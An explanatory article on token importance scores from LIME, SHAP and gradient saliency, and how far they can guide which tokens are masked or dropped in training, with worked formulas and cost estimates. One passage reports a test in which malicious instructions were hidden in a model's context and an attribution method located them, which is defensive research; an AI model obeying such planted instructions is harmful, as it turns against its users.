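# Token importance scores from LIME and gradient saliency, and how far to trust them when choosing what to mask or drop in training

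## What a token importance score is and what it is used for

A token importance score measures how much one piece of a text matters to what a language model computes from it. If a model judges film reviews, "tedious" will probably get a large score and "a" a small one. Researchers also call these scores attributions and usually show them as a heatmap over the words. Most methods for computing them fall into two families. LIME and other perturbation methods hide parts of the text and record how the output changes, while gradient saliency computes the score from a derivative.

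Most of these methods began as a way to explain a model to a person. Some researchers now also use the scores to decide which tokens a model should learn from, which to mask and which to drop. Scores that are good enough for a heatmap may not be good enough for these decisions.

### Tokens, outputs and gradients

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For example, "Can you stop the dog from" becomes six tokens. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector that represents it, and does all later arithmetic on those vectors.

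In this example, the model outputs one raw number, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the next token in the real text is "barking", the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "barking", which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. A classifier works the same way, except that it has one logit per label ("positive", "negative") instead of one per possible next token.

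The gradient is a set of derivatives, each giving the rate at which the output or the loss changes when one of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient saliency uses the gradient with respect to the input embeddings, without changing the parameters.

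### The four things that fix a score

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, defines an attribution method as a function that takes an input and a model and returns what contributed most to the prediction. In practice two arguments are too few. Someone also has to decide which number coming out of the model needs explaining, and what it means for a token to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put all four on a checklist of what a study should report. In symbols, the score of token *i* is

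$$s_i = S_i(f, x, o, r)$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the input, *o* the output and *r* the reference that stands for "absent". Change any of the four and the score answers a different question.

Of the choices that define a token importance score, the output being explained is the easiest to overlook. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) examined why GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually give the most weight to the token just before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable because English needs an "-ing" verb after "from", but "crying" and "walking" would also be grammatical. Yin and Neubig therefore explained the difference between two outputs. With the same model and sentence, "dog" stood out when they compared "barking" with "crying", and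 "stop" stood out when they compared it with "walking". Even choosing to explain the loss instead of the probability flips the sign of the score, because a token that raises the probability of the right answer lowers its loss.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate how scores depend on the reference with a toy model that multiplies its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Integrated gradients, a gradient method that measures against a reference, gives each input a score of ½ when the reference is (0, 0), which stands for "nothing there", because neither input has any effect without the other. When the reference is (1, 0), the first input already has its full value, so it scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both pairs of scores are correct, and each adds up to the change in output between reference and input.

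Text has no natural value to stand for a missing token. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero vectors, padding tokens, mask symbols, average embeddings and random text as candidates. Deleting the token is also possible, but it can leave text that people wouldn't write, such as "Can you stop the from". In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 existing methods that work by simulating the removal of part of the input. The methods differ in how they remove it, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the effects as one number per feature.

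A word's importance score depends on the whole text it appears in. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's model-inspection software, the Learning Interpretability Tool, uses the phrase "a sometimes tedious film", in which LIME gives "sometimes" a positive score. Changing "tedious" to "exciting" makes that score negative. This makes sense because "sometimes" softens a criticism in the first phrase and a compliment in the second.

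Token importance scores also depend on the model. Two models can make the same prediction in different ways, so their scores may differ. A single model's scores can also change during training, which matters a good deal when they are used to guide that training.

### Explaining a prediction and selecting tokens

When the purpose is explanation, a person uses the scores to investigate why the model produced its output. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". Bau Lab's notes suggest checking whether "cabinets" has a high score, a sign that the model matched the verb to the wrong noun. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial describes a case where the scores conflict. A classifier judged a review of an actress's performance to be negative, and the question was whether "actress" and "her" had contributed. Two gradient methods scored these words as supporting the negative verdict,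 while LIME gave them a small score in the other direction. Changing the words to "actor" and "his" left the prediction nearly the same, which was a reason not to read much into either set of scores.

When importance scores are used to choose which tokens to mask or drop, a program acts on them without a person reading them. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025) note in *IMPACTX* that most research on explanation serves human readers, but that interest is growing in using explanations automatically to improve the systems themselves. Their own work concerns images. For text, *Typhoon* (2023) turns the gradient of the loss into a probability of masking each token. *Learning to Focus* (2025) compares gradients between a strong "teacher" model and a weaker "student", marks the tokens that seem to mislead the student, and prunes them from training samples.

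People are bad at checking importance scores, so their judgments shouldn't be given too much weight. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, describe an earlier experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as if they had predicted the sentiment, and participants made up reasons for them. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that word length affects how important people think a word is, even when the highlighting shows its importance explicitly.

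Small errors in importance scores may not matter much to a human reader. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people highlighted stretches of a curve and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify it. The highlights overlapped with the stretch that determined the classification by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Predictions got worse at 70 and 55%, but the comparison between 85 and 100% was inconclusive. A training program, however, acts on every error, so if 15% of the selected tokens are wrong, it masks or deletes all of those too.

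A bad choice of tokens to mask or drop doesn't raise an error. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) defines a silent bug as one that makes a program behave incorrectly without crashing or raising an error. *torchtest2* (2026) examined 27 real silent bugs from two collections, and a tool that tests the model before training could not catch 21 of them. Most were in the code around the model, such as the training loop and the data pipeline. A bad token selection enters at the same place, and it is arguably harder to catch than a bug, since the code may be doing exactly what its writer intended. The loss still falls, and the run ends with a working model, perhaps a slightly worse one than it would otherwise have been. Finding that out requires training another model on a different selection. The natural comparison is a random control, which is the same experiment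 with an equal number of tokens chosen at random.

### Two kinds of training and two kinds of masking

What a selected token goes through depends on the training task. In masked language modelling, the program hides some tokens and trains the model to restore them from the rest. *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log P_\theta(t_i \mid \mathbf{T}_{\mathcal{M}})$$

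where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of hidden positions, $t_i$ the original token at position *i* and $\mathbf{T}_{\mathcal{M}}$ the text with a mask symbol at each hidden position. Google's BERT made the method popular, with 15% of the tokens chosen at random. It is still in use: *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes models that train on the same task, with a fresh masking rate anywhere between 0 and 100% for each text.

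Ordinary next-token training hides nothing except the future. The model predicts each token from the ones before it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Suppose a method has picked out "sky" in "The sky is blue". Masking the token can mean two things. Input masking hides it from the model, so the model cannot use it as context. Loss masking leaves it in the text but does not train the model to predict it. A third option is to drop the token.

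| What happens to "sky" | What the model reads | What the loss counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (next-token training) | The sky is blue | sky, is, blue |
| Loss masking (next-token training) | The sky is blue | is, blue |
| Input masking (masked language modelling) | The ____ is blue | sky |
| Dropping (next-token training) | The is blue | is, blue |

The middle two rows are nearly opposites. Masked language modelling hides "sky" from the model and trains it to predict the word, while loss masking leaves "sky" in the input but doesn't train the model to predict it. So even a perfect list of the important tokens would not be enough to decide what to do with them.

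Loss masking is routine when developers adapt a model to a task. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a program for this purpose, has an example with the prompt "The sky is" and the completion "blue". By default the program counts only the completion in the loss. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) applies loss masking to selected sentences inside the model's training answers. It gives each target token a weight $w_t$, which is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other, so that for a single answer the loss becomes in essence

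$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The divisor *T* still counts all the target tokens, so the remaining ones weigh as much as before. The masked sentence also stays in the context of everything after it.

Hiding tokens and predicting them have separate effects, though masked language modelling normally ties the two together. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) varied the two separately. Models trained with 40% of the tokens hidden and all of those in the loss reached 84.5% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 83.7% with 40% hidden but only 20% in the loss, and 84.1% with 20% hidden and 20% in the loss. These gaps are small, but most of the other combinations they tried also suggest that accuracy rises with more prediction and falls with more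 hiding.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A score is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two must be kept separate. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge is probably worse off than with an explanation that looks like nonsense.

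A faithful score can also look wrong. Qu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that "problems" counted towards a positive verdict and, for car products, "fit" towards a negative one. The classifiers were logistic regression models, which give each word a single coefficient, so these scores were certainly faithful to the model. "Fit" counted as negative because customers mention it when a part did not fit and rarely when it did. Someone using common sense to clean up a list of important words might well have removed it.

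People therefore cannot establish that the scores are faithful by looking at them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the scores does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

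Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will be inaccurate somewhere. There is still no settled way to measure that degree. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect tests based on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

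For use in training, the scores need to track what the model's output depends on, and the tokens it depends on need to be the right ones to mask, keep or drop. The scores don't need to look plausible to a person, because nobody has to be convinced by them. How far should someone training a model trust LIME and gradient saliency on the first two points?

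## Scores from hiding tokens: leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP

The simplest way to score a token is to take it out and run the model again. The leave-one-out score of token *i* is the output for the full text minus the output for the text without it:

$$s_i = f_o(x) - f_o(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f_o$ is the output being explained, such as the probability of the label "negative", and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with token *i* removed or replaced. If a classifier gives "a tedious film" a 95% chance of being negative and "a film" a 55% chance, "tedious" scores 0.40. Scoring a text of *d* tokens takes *d* + 1 runs of the model, one for each token and one for the full text.

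*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) is an early example in language processing. It erases words, phrases, single dimensions of the word vectors, and units inside the network. According to *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), a review of such methods, a dimension's importance is the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over a whole corpus. Erasing something can also improve the model's decision. The 2016 paper uses these cases for error analysis, because they point to parts of the input that the model should not have relied on. They are also relevant to choosing which tokens to drop from training data.

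Leave-one-out tests each token only while all the others are present. If a review contains both "tedious" and "dull", removing either one may change the model's prediction very little. LIME and SHAP hide tokens in many combinations, then work out how much each token contributed to the change in the prediction.

### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to run the model, without access to its internals, and "local" means that each explanation is for one input. A model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave roughly like a simple linear model on texts similar to that input.

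Their released software, the LIME package, does the following with a text by default:

1. Split the text into words and list the *d* distinct ones. A vector of *d* ones stands for the full text.
2. Draw a number *s* between 1 and *d*, with every number equally likely. Pick *s* of the words at random, delete them from the text and set their entries in the vector to 0.
3. Run the model on what remains and record the probability of the label.
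4. Repeat until there are 5,000 texts, counting the original.
5. Give each text a weight that depends on how close its vector is to the vector of all ones.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from the zeros and ones, with the heavier texts counting for more. The coefficient of a word is its score.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

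where $z'$ is a vector of zeros and ones, $z$ the shortened text that goes with it, $f(z)$ the model's output, $g(z')$ the linear model's guess and $\pi_x(z)$ the weight. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity. For text, it is infinite if the linear model uses more than *K* words and zero otherwise, so the explanation can never have more than *K* words in it.

Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses the words first and then fits their coefficients. The paper chooses them with Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. When *K* is above six (the default is ten), the code instead fits all the words with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without zeroing them, then keeps the *K* words with the largest coefficients in absolute value and fits those again. When *K* is six or less, it adds words one at a time, each time taking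 the one that improves the fit most.

Ten words are probably enough for a person reading a heatmap, but a program that ranks every token in a 300-word text will have no score for most of them unless someone changes this setting.

A second default, which matters even more for language models, is that LIME treats a word as the same word wherever it appears. If "good" occurs ten times, LIME removes all ten at once and gives them one shared score. The LIME documentation recommends turning this off only if the classifier uses word order in some way, as every modern language model does. With the option off, each occurrence gets its own score, and the software replaces a hidden word with the string "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. No language model has learned that this string means "missing", and later work such as LIME-LLM tries to find a better replacement.

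LIME scores its own words rather than the model's tokens. The package splits text at anything that isn't a letter, digit or underscore, so "don't" becomes "don" and "t", but the model may split it differently. Someone who wants to mask tokens has to map LIME's scores onto the model's tokens.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out test posts. Despite this accuracy, LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from email headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. In the LIME package's tutorial, a similar classifier gave a post a 0.57 probability of "atheism", and LIME gave "Host" and "NNTP" scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words should leave 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31,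 and according to the tutorial the real output was close to that.

For every text, the LIME software returns $R^2$, the share of the (weighted) variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit accounts for. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and that the quality of the fit can reveal this. A program that selects tokens by their LIME scores could at least skip the texts where $R^2$ is low.

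### How local is "local"?

The weight in step 5 comes from the cosine similarity between the vector of the shortened text and the vector of all ones. Take a text of ten different words and remove three. The vector has seven ones, so the similarity is

$$\frac{7}{\sqrt{7}\,\sqrt{10}} = \sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.837$$

The distance is one minus this, or 0.163. The code multiplies it by 100, divides by the kernel width, which is 25 by default, and computes

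$$\pi = \sqrt{\exp\!\left(-\frac{16.3^2}{25^2}\right)} \approx 0.81$$

Removing nine words lowers the similarity to $\sqrt{0.1}$ and the weight to about 0.02. In general, removing *s* of *d* distinct words gives a weight of $\exp\!\big(-8\,(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2\big)$, so the weight depends only on the share of words removed.

The weight falls slowly as words are removed, and a text that has lost half its words still counts about half as much as the original. Since every number of removals is equally likely, the average sample of the ten-word text has lost 5.5 words, or 3.3 after weighting. The weighted average loss is proportionally similar in longer texts, at about 30 words for a text with 100 distinct words, where only around 50 of the 5,000 samples are missing exactly one.

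A LIME score is closer to the average effect of a word across many versions of the text with words removed, some with hardly any left, so it isn't "local" in the ordinary sense of measuring small changes. Leave-one-out is. This is a drawback of LIME for a reader who wants to know why the model reacted to this exact text. It might be an advantage for training, because masked language modelling also hides many tokens at once, and a token's effect when many others are missing may be the more relevant quantity.

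Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, know of no principled way to choose the width, and find the default of 25 unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, with the same text and model, the score of the word "came" is negative when the width is about 10 and positive once it is above 20.

### What the coefficients mean

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same text give somewhat different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of samples grows, the scores approach fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the settings, and they found a formula for those values.

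Their guarantee on how many samples are enough is very loose. The number it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and with the default width it contains a factor of $e^{160}$, or about $10^{69}$. Nobody needs that many in practice, and in their experiments 5,000 samples already gave scores scattered around the predicted values. But the theorem is too loose to show whether 5,000 is enough for a given text.

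When the kernel is very wide, so that all samples count equally, the formula becomes easy to read. Up to a constant factor and small corrections, the score of word *j* is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f \mid w_j \text{ present}\big] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid w_k \text{ present}\big]$$

The first term is the model's average output over the samples that still contain word *j*. The second is roughly the same average for a typical other word. A word therefore scores high if the output tends to be higher when that word is kept than when a typical other word is kept.

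If a model is the sum of two smaller models, its LIME scores are the sums of theirs. Mardaoui and Garreau use this to work out the scores for two kinds of model where everyone can agree what the right answer looks like.

The linear model multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient and adds up the results. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. LIME gives each word a score of about 1.36 times its contribution to that sum, so it ranks the words correctly. The extra 36% arises because each document's TF-IDF values are scaled to form a vector of length one, so deleting some words makes the values of the remaining ones larger. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a text in which no word dominates, but it matched experiments with the default kernel well.

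The other kind is a decision tree that checks whether certain words are present. The simplest one outputs 1 if a given word is there and 0 if it isn't. LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0, which is exactly right. When the tree outputs 1 only if *p* particular words are all there, each of the *p* words gets a clearly positive score and the rest get scores near zero. With a very wide kernel, the formulas put the gap between the two groups at

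$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

or 1 for a single word, 0.5 for a pair and 0.3 for three.

A slightly richer tree from the same paper outputs 1 if "food" is in the review, or if "about" and "everything" both are. Suppose that all three appear in a text of ten different words. With the default kernel, the formulas give "food" a score of 0.55, "about" and "everything" 0.21 each, and the other seven words about 0.01. This seems a fair description of the tree, since "food" is enough by itself and the other two need each other. Making the kernel very wide raises "food" to 0.71 and leaves "about" and "everything" at 0.21. (Leave-one-out gives all three words 0, since the tree still outputs 1 whichever one is missing.)

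These are good results for LIME, but they concern models simple enough to understand without it. Mardaoui and Garreau leave more complex models to future work and ignore the step that keeps only the top words. A neural language model is neither a short decision tree nor a sum over words, so their proofs show that LIME passes a basic test but don't establish how accurate it is on the models people train.

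### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

In the tree example, the LIME scores add up to 1.05, while the output rises by 1, from 0 for an empty text to 1 for the full one. Shapley values always add up to exactly the change in output. They come from game theory, where they were meant to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here, the members are tokens.

Imagine starting with an empty text and adding the words back one at a time in random order. Each word gets credit for the change in output at the moment it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In symbols, with *F* the set of all tokens and $f(S)$ the output when only the tokens in *S* are present:

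$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of token orderings in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before token *i*. Leave-one-out is the single term in which *S* contains every other token.

For the tree, only the order of "food", "about" and "everything" matters, and there are six orders. "Food" changes the output from 0 to 1 unless it comes last, which happens in two of the six orders, so its value is 4/6, or about 0.67. "About" changes the output only if "everything" is already there and "food" isn't, which happens in one order, so its value is 1/6, or about 0.17. "Everything" has the same value as "about", and the three values add up to 1.

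Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values and LIME together under the name SHAP. They looked at all methods that explain an output as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present, and asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
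- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever else is present, its score doesn't go down.

They showed that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME belongs to the same family but lacks local accuracy, consistency or both, because it uses a kernel and penalty chosen by rule of thumb.

The repair is surprisingly small. Keep LIME's linear fit, remove the complexity penalty, and give a sample in which *k* of the *M* tokens remain the weight

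$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The coefficients of the fit are then exactly the Shapley values if the fit covers every subset. Lundberg and Lee call this method Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the linear model to match the original model's output exactly on both. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) also derives Kernel SHAP as a linear approximation to the model, with its own way of sampling the neighbourhood.

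For a text of ten different words, the two kernels spread their weight like this:

| Words removed | LIME: weight of one sample | LIME: share of total weight | Kernel SHAP: share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 18% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 11% | 7% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 4% | 8% |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 20% |

(The Kernel SHAP column leaves out the two infinite weights.) Kernel SHAP gives as much weight to texts with one word left as to texts with one word missing, because a token is as likely to arrive first as last in the random orders. This weighting also makes Kernel SHAP even less local than LIME. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that sensible kernels do not all give about the same scores. The Shapley kernel significantly changed how much credit each feature got for non-linear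 effects, compared with LIME's kernel.

The uniqueness result shows that anyone who wants the three properties has to use Shapley values. It doesn't prove that SHAP scores are the correct ones, though it is sometimes taken that way. Someone choosing tokens for training may not want those properties. One of them is that the scores add up to the output, which is useful for dividing credit, but a ranking of tokens doesn't depend on the total.

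The result also takes $f(S)$ as given, so it doesn't specify what replaces the missing tokens. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the model's expected output given the tokens in $S$, averaged over everything that could fill the gaps. Computing that for text would require a good model of which words could appear there, so they suggest simplifying assumptions, such as treating the features as independent, which words in a sentence clearly are not. If the software deletes the missing words instead, the Shapley values are fair shares of the change in the model's output caused by deleting words.

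### Models that generate text

A classifier has an obvious output to explain. A model that writes a paragraph has thousands of possible next tokens at every step, and the paragraph itself isn't a number. The usual solution is to keep the text that the model wrote and ask how probable it remains when parts of the input are missing. The probability of a response $R$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

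$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(r_t \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

where $C$ is the context, such as a news article, and $Q$ the question about it. The model doesn't have to write anything new. One run on the shortened context together with the old response gives all the factors.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a LIME-type method to score whole sentences of the context instead of words. For each sample, it removes a random set of sentences, with every subset equally likely, so on average half the context is gone. It then fits a linear model to the logit of the response's probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The raw probability would be a bad target because it has to stay between 0 and 1, and it is tiny for a long response. For example, fifty tokens with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about $10^{-15}$. The method weights all samples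 equally instead of using a distance kernel.

The fit uses Lasso, on the grounds that only a few sentences normally matter for any one statement. In one example, Meta's Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and the method used only 32 runs. An ordinary linear fit cannot find 98 coefficients from 32 numbers, but a sparse one can if nearly all the coefficients are zero. Two sentences were responsible for most of the answer. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone, and a linear model works well when effects add in this way.

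Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They measured how far the log-probability of the response fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets. With 32 runs, their method matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and leave-one-out for both Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-3-mini, and using up to 256 runs could improve it further. The method is fitted to the effects of removing sentences, and both tests measure those same effects, so they favour methods based on removal over those based on gradients or attention.

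They also used the scores to drop text, though not in training. The model answered a question, the method picked out the sentences behind the answer, and the model answered again with only those sentences as context. On two question-answering collections, the second answers were better on average. In another experiment, they hid malicious instructions in the context, and the method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. These results are encouraging for finding the piece of text that drives an output. They are weaker evidence for ranking all the tokens in an ordinary training text, where the influence may be spread more evenly and Lasso would give most tokens the same score of zero.

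Keeping the response fixed can make a source seem less important than it was. Suppose the context introduces a scientist called Okonkwo, and the response uses the name in its first and second sentences. In the second sentence, the model can copy the name from the first, so removing the source from the context hardly lowers the name's probability. The source may therefore get a low score for the second sentence, even though the model would never have written the name without it.

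Most software lets the user choose the size of the pieces. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, can score tokens, words or sentences, with words as the default, and can explain either the logit or the probability. Larger pieces need fewer runs and leave the remaining text more natural, but a high score for a sentence doesn't show which of its tokens to mask.

The name "LIME" also covers rather different procedures. Interpreto's version uses 100 samples by default and hides each piece with a probability of one half. The original uses 5,000 samples and, for each one, first picks at random how many words to delete. The ferret library runs the original code with at most 5,000 samples, but by default it masks tokens rather than deleting them. A paper that says only that it "used LIME" therefore doesn't give enough detail for someone to reproduce its scores.

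### The cost in model runs

All these methods spend nearly all their time running the model, so the number of runs is a good measure of cost.

| Method | Runs for one text | 10 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *d* + 1 | 11 | 1,001 |
| LIME, original defaults | fixed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^d$ | 1,024 | about $10^{301}$ |
| Kernel SHAP, sampled | chosen by the user | up to 1,024 | chosen by the user |
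| ContextCite | 32 to 256, on sentences | – | 32 to 256 |

LIME's default of 5,000 samples is more than a very short text needs. Ten words have only 1,024 subsets, so many of the samples are repeats, and running the model once on each subset would give exact Shapley values with about a fifth of the runs. Much longer texts have too many subsets for exact values, so Kernel SHAP uses a sample of them. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that Kernel SHAP draws subsets in proportion to their weight, because most contribute very little. Lundberg and Lee found that fitting all the scores together in one regression takes fewer runs than averaging over random orders for each feature separately, for the same accuracy.

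The software can reuse the same 5,000 shortened texts for every label of a classifier, repeating only the linear fit. With a model that predicts the next token, one run gives the probability of every token in the text, so the same set of runs can provide scores for many predictions.

The computing time is tolerable for explaining a single prediction. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for one image with Google's Inception network. Hardware has improved a lot since then. Training requires far more computation because every text needs scores. One training step on a text involves a forward pass and a backward pass, which together take roughly three times the computation of a forward pass alone. For a text of 1,000 tokens, scoring every token by leave-one-out would therefore take around 330 times as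 much computation as training on the text once, and LIME with its original settings would take around 1,700 times as much. Even 32 runs per text would take about ten times as much computation as the training itself, and would score sentences rather than tokens.

A developer can reduce the compute needed by scoring only a small part of the data, using a much smaller model to do the scoring, or computing the scores once and keeping them for the whole run. But a smaller model's scores describe what that model depends on, and scores computed at the start of the run are out of date after a few thousand steps.

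## Scores from gradients

Gradient saliency takes much less computation than LIME. One run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives, give a score for every token, however long the text is. The drawback is that a derivative describes the effect of a very small change to the input, while masking or dropping a token is a large change.

### Differentiating with respect to a token

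The method is easiest to see with images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near a given image $I_0$ its score for class *c* is approximately

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

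so they use the size of the derivative in place of the weight. A pixel in a colour image has three derivatives, and they keep the largest in absolute value. Combined with a program that segments images by colour, these scores were good enough to enter a competition for locating objects. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of images, against 29.9% for the winner, but its network had never seen a label showing where an object was.

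A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can't become slightly more "tedious". The model receives it as a position in a list, and the next position may hold an unrelated word. What can change slightly is the token's embedding. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, therefore took the derivative there:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

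where $e_i$ is the embedding of token *i*. The result is a vector with as many numbers as the embedding. Their heatmaps have a row for each word and a column for each of 60 dimensions, coloured by the absolute value of the derivative.

Another option is to differentiate with respect to the token's one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the actual token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives $e_i$, and the multiplication also works with fractional entries such as 0.99, so the derivative exists. By the chain rule, its entry for vocabulary token *v* is $e_v \cdot g_i$. For the token in the text, this is $e_i \cdot g_i$, which is gradient × input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) notes the same equivalence for DNA sequences, which have a four-letter alphabet.

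### Turning the vector into one number

A ranking needs one number per token. The usual choices are the length of the gradient vector (the L2 norm), the sum of its absolute values (the L1 norm) and its dot product with the embedding. Suppose a token has the two-dimensional embedding (2, −1). Here are its scores for three possible gradients:

| Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
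| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a small distance. It is never negative, so "tedious" and "delightful" can both score high for the label "negative", even though "tedious" supports the label and "delightful" counts against it. The direction of fastest change also doesn't usually lead to the embedding of a real word.

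The dot product has a sign, but it only measures change along the line between the embedding and zero. In the last row of the table, the dot product is zero even though the output is sensitive to the token, because all of the sensitivity is in other directions. The dot product also grows with the length of the embedding, which the norms don't include.

For training, the gradient's norm may be enough to find tokens that the output is sensitive to, but separating tokens that help a prediction from those that hurt it requires a signed score.

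### Gradient × input as an estimate of removal

The dot product has a clearer meaning than the norms because it estimates a leave-one-out score. For a small change $\delta$ in the embedding of token *i*, with the rest of the text fixed,

$$f(e_i + \delta) \approx f(e_i) + g_i \cdot \delta$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. Setting $\delta = -e_i$ replaces the embedding with the zero vector, and rearranging gives

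$$f(e_i) - f(0) \approx g_i \cdot e_i$$

The left side is the token's leave-one-out score when the token is replaced with the zero vector, so a single backward pass estimates this score for every token.

By the same formula, replacing token *i* with vocabulary token *v* should change the output by about $g_i \cdot (e_v - e_i)$, so the same backward pass also estimates the effect of swapping in any word or a mask symbol.

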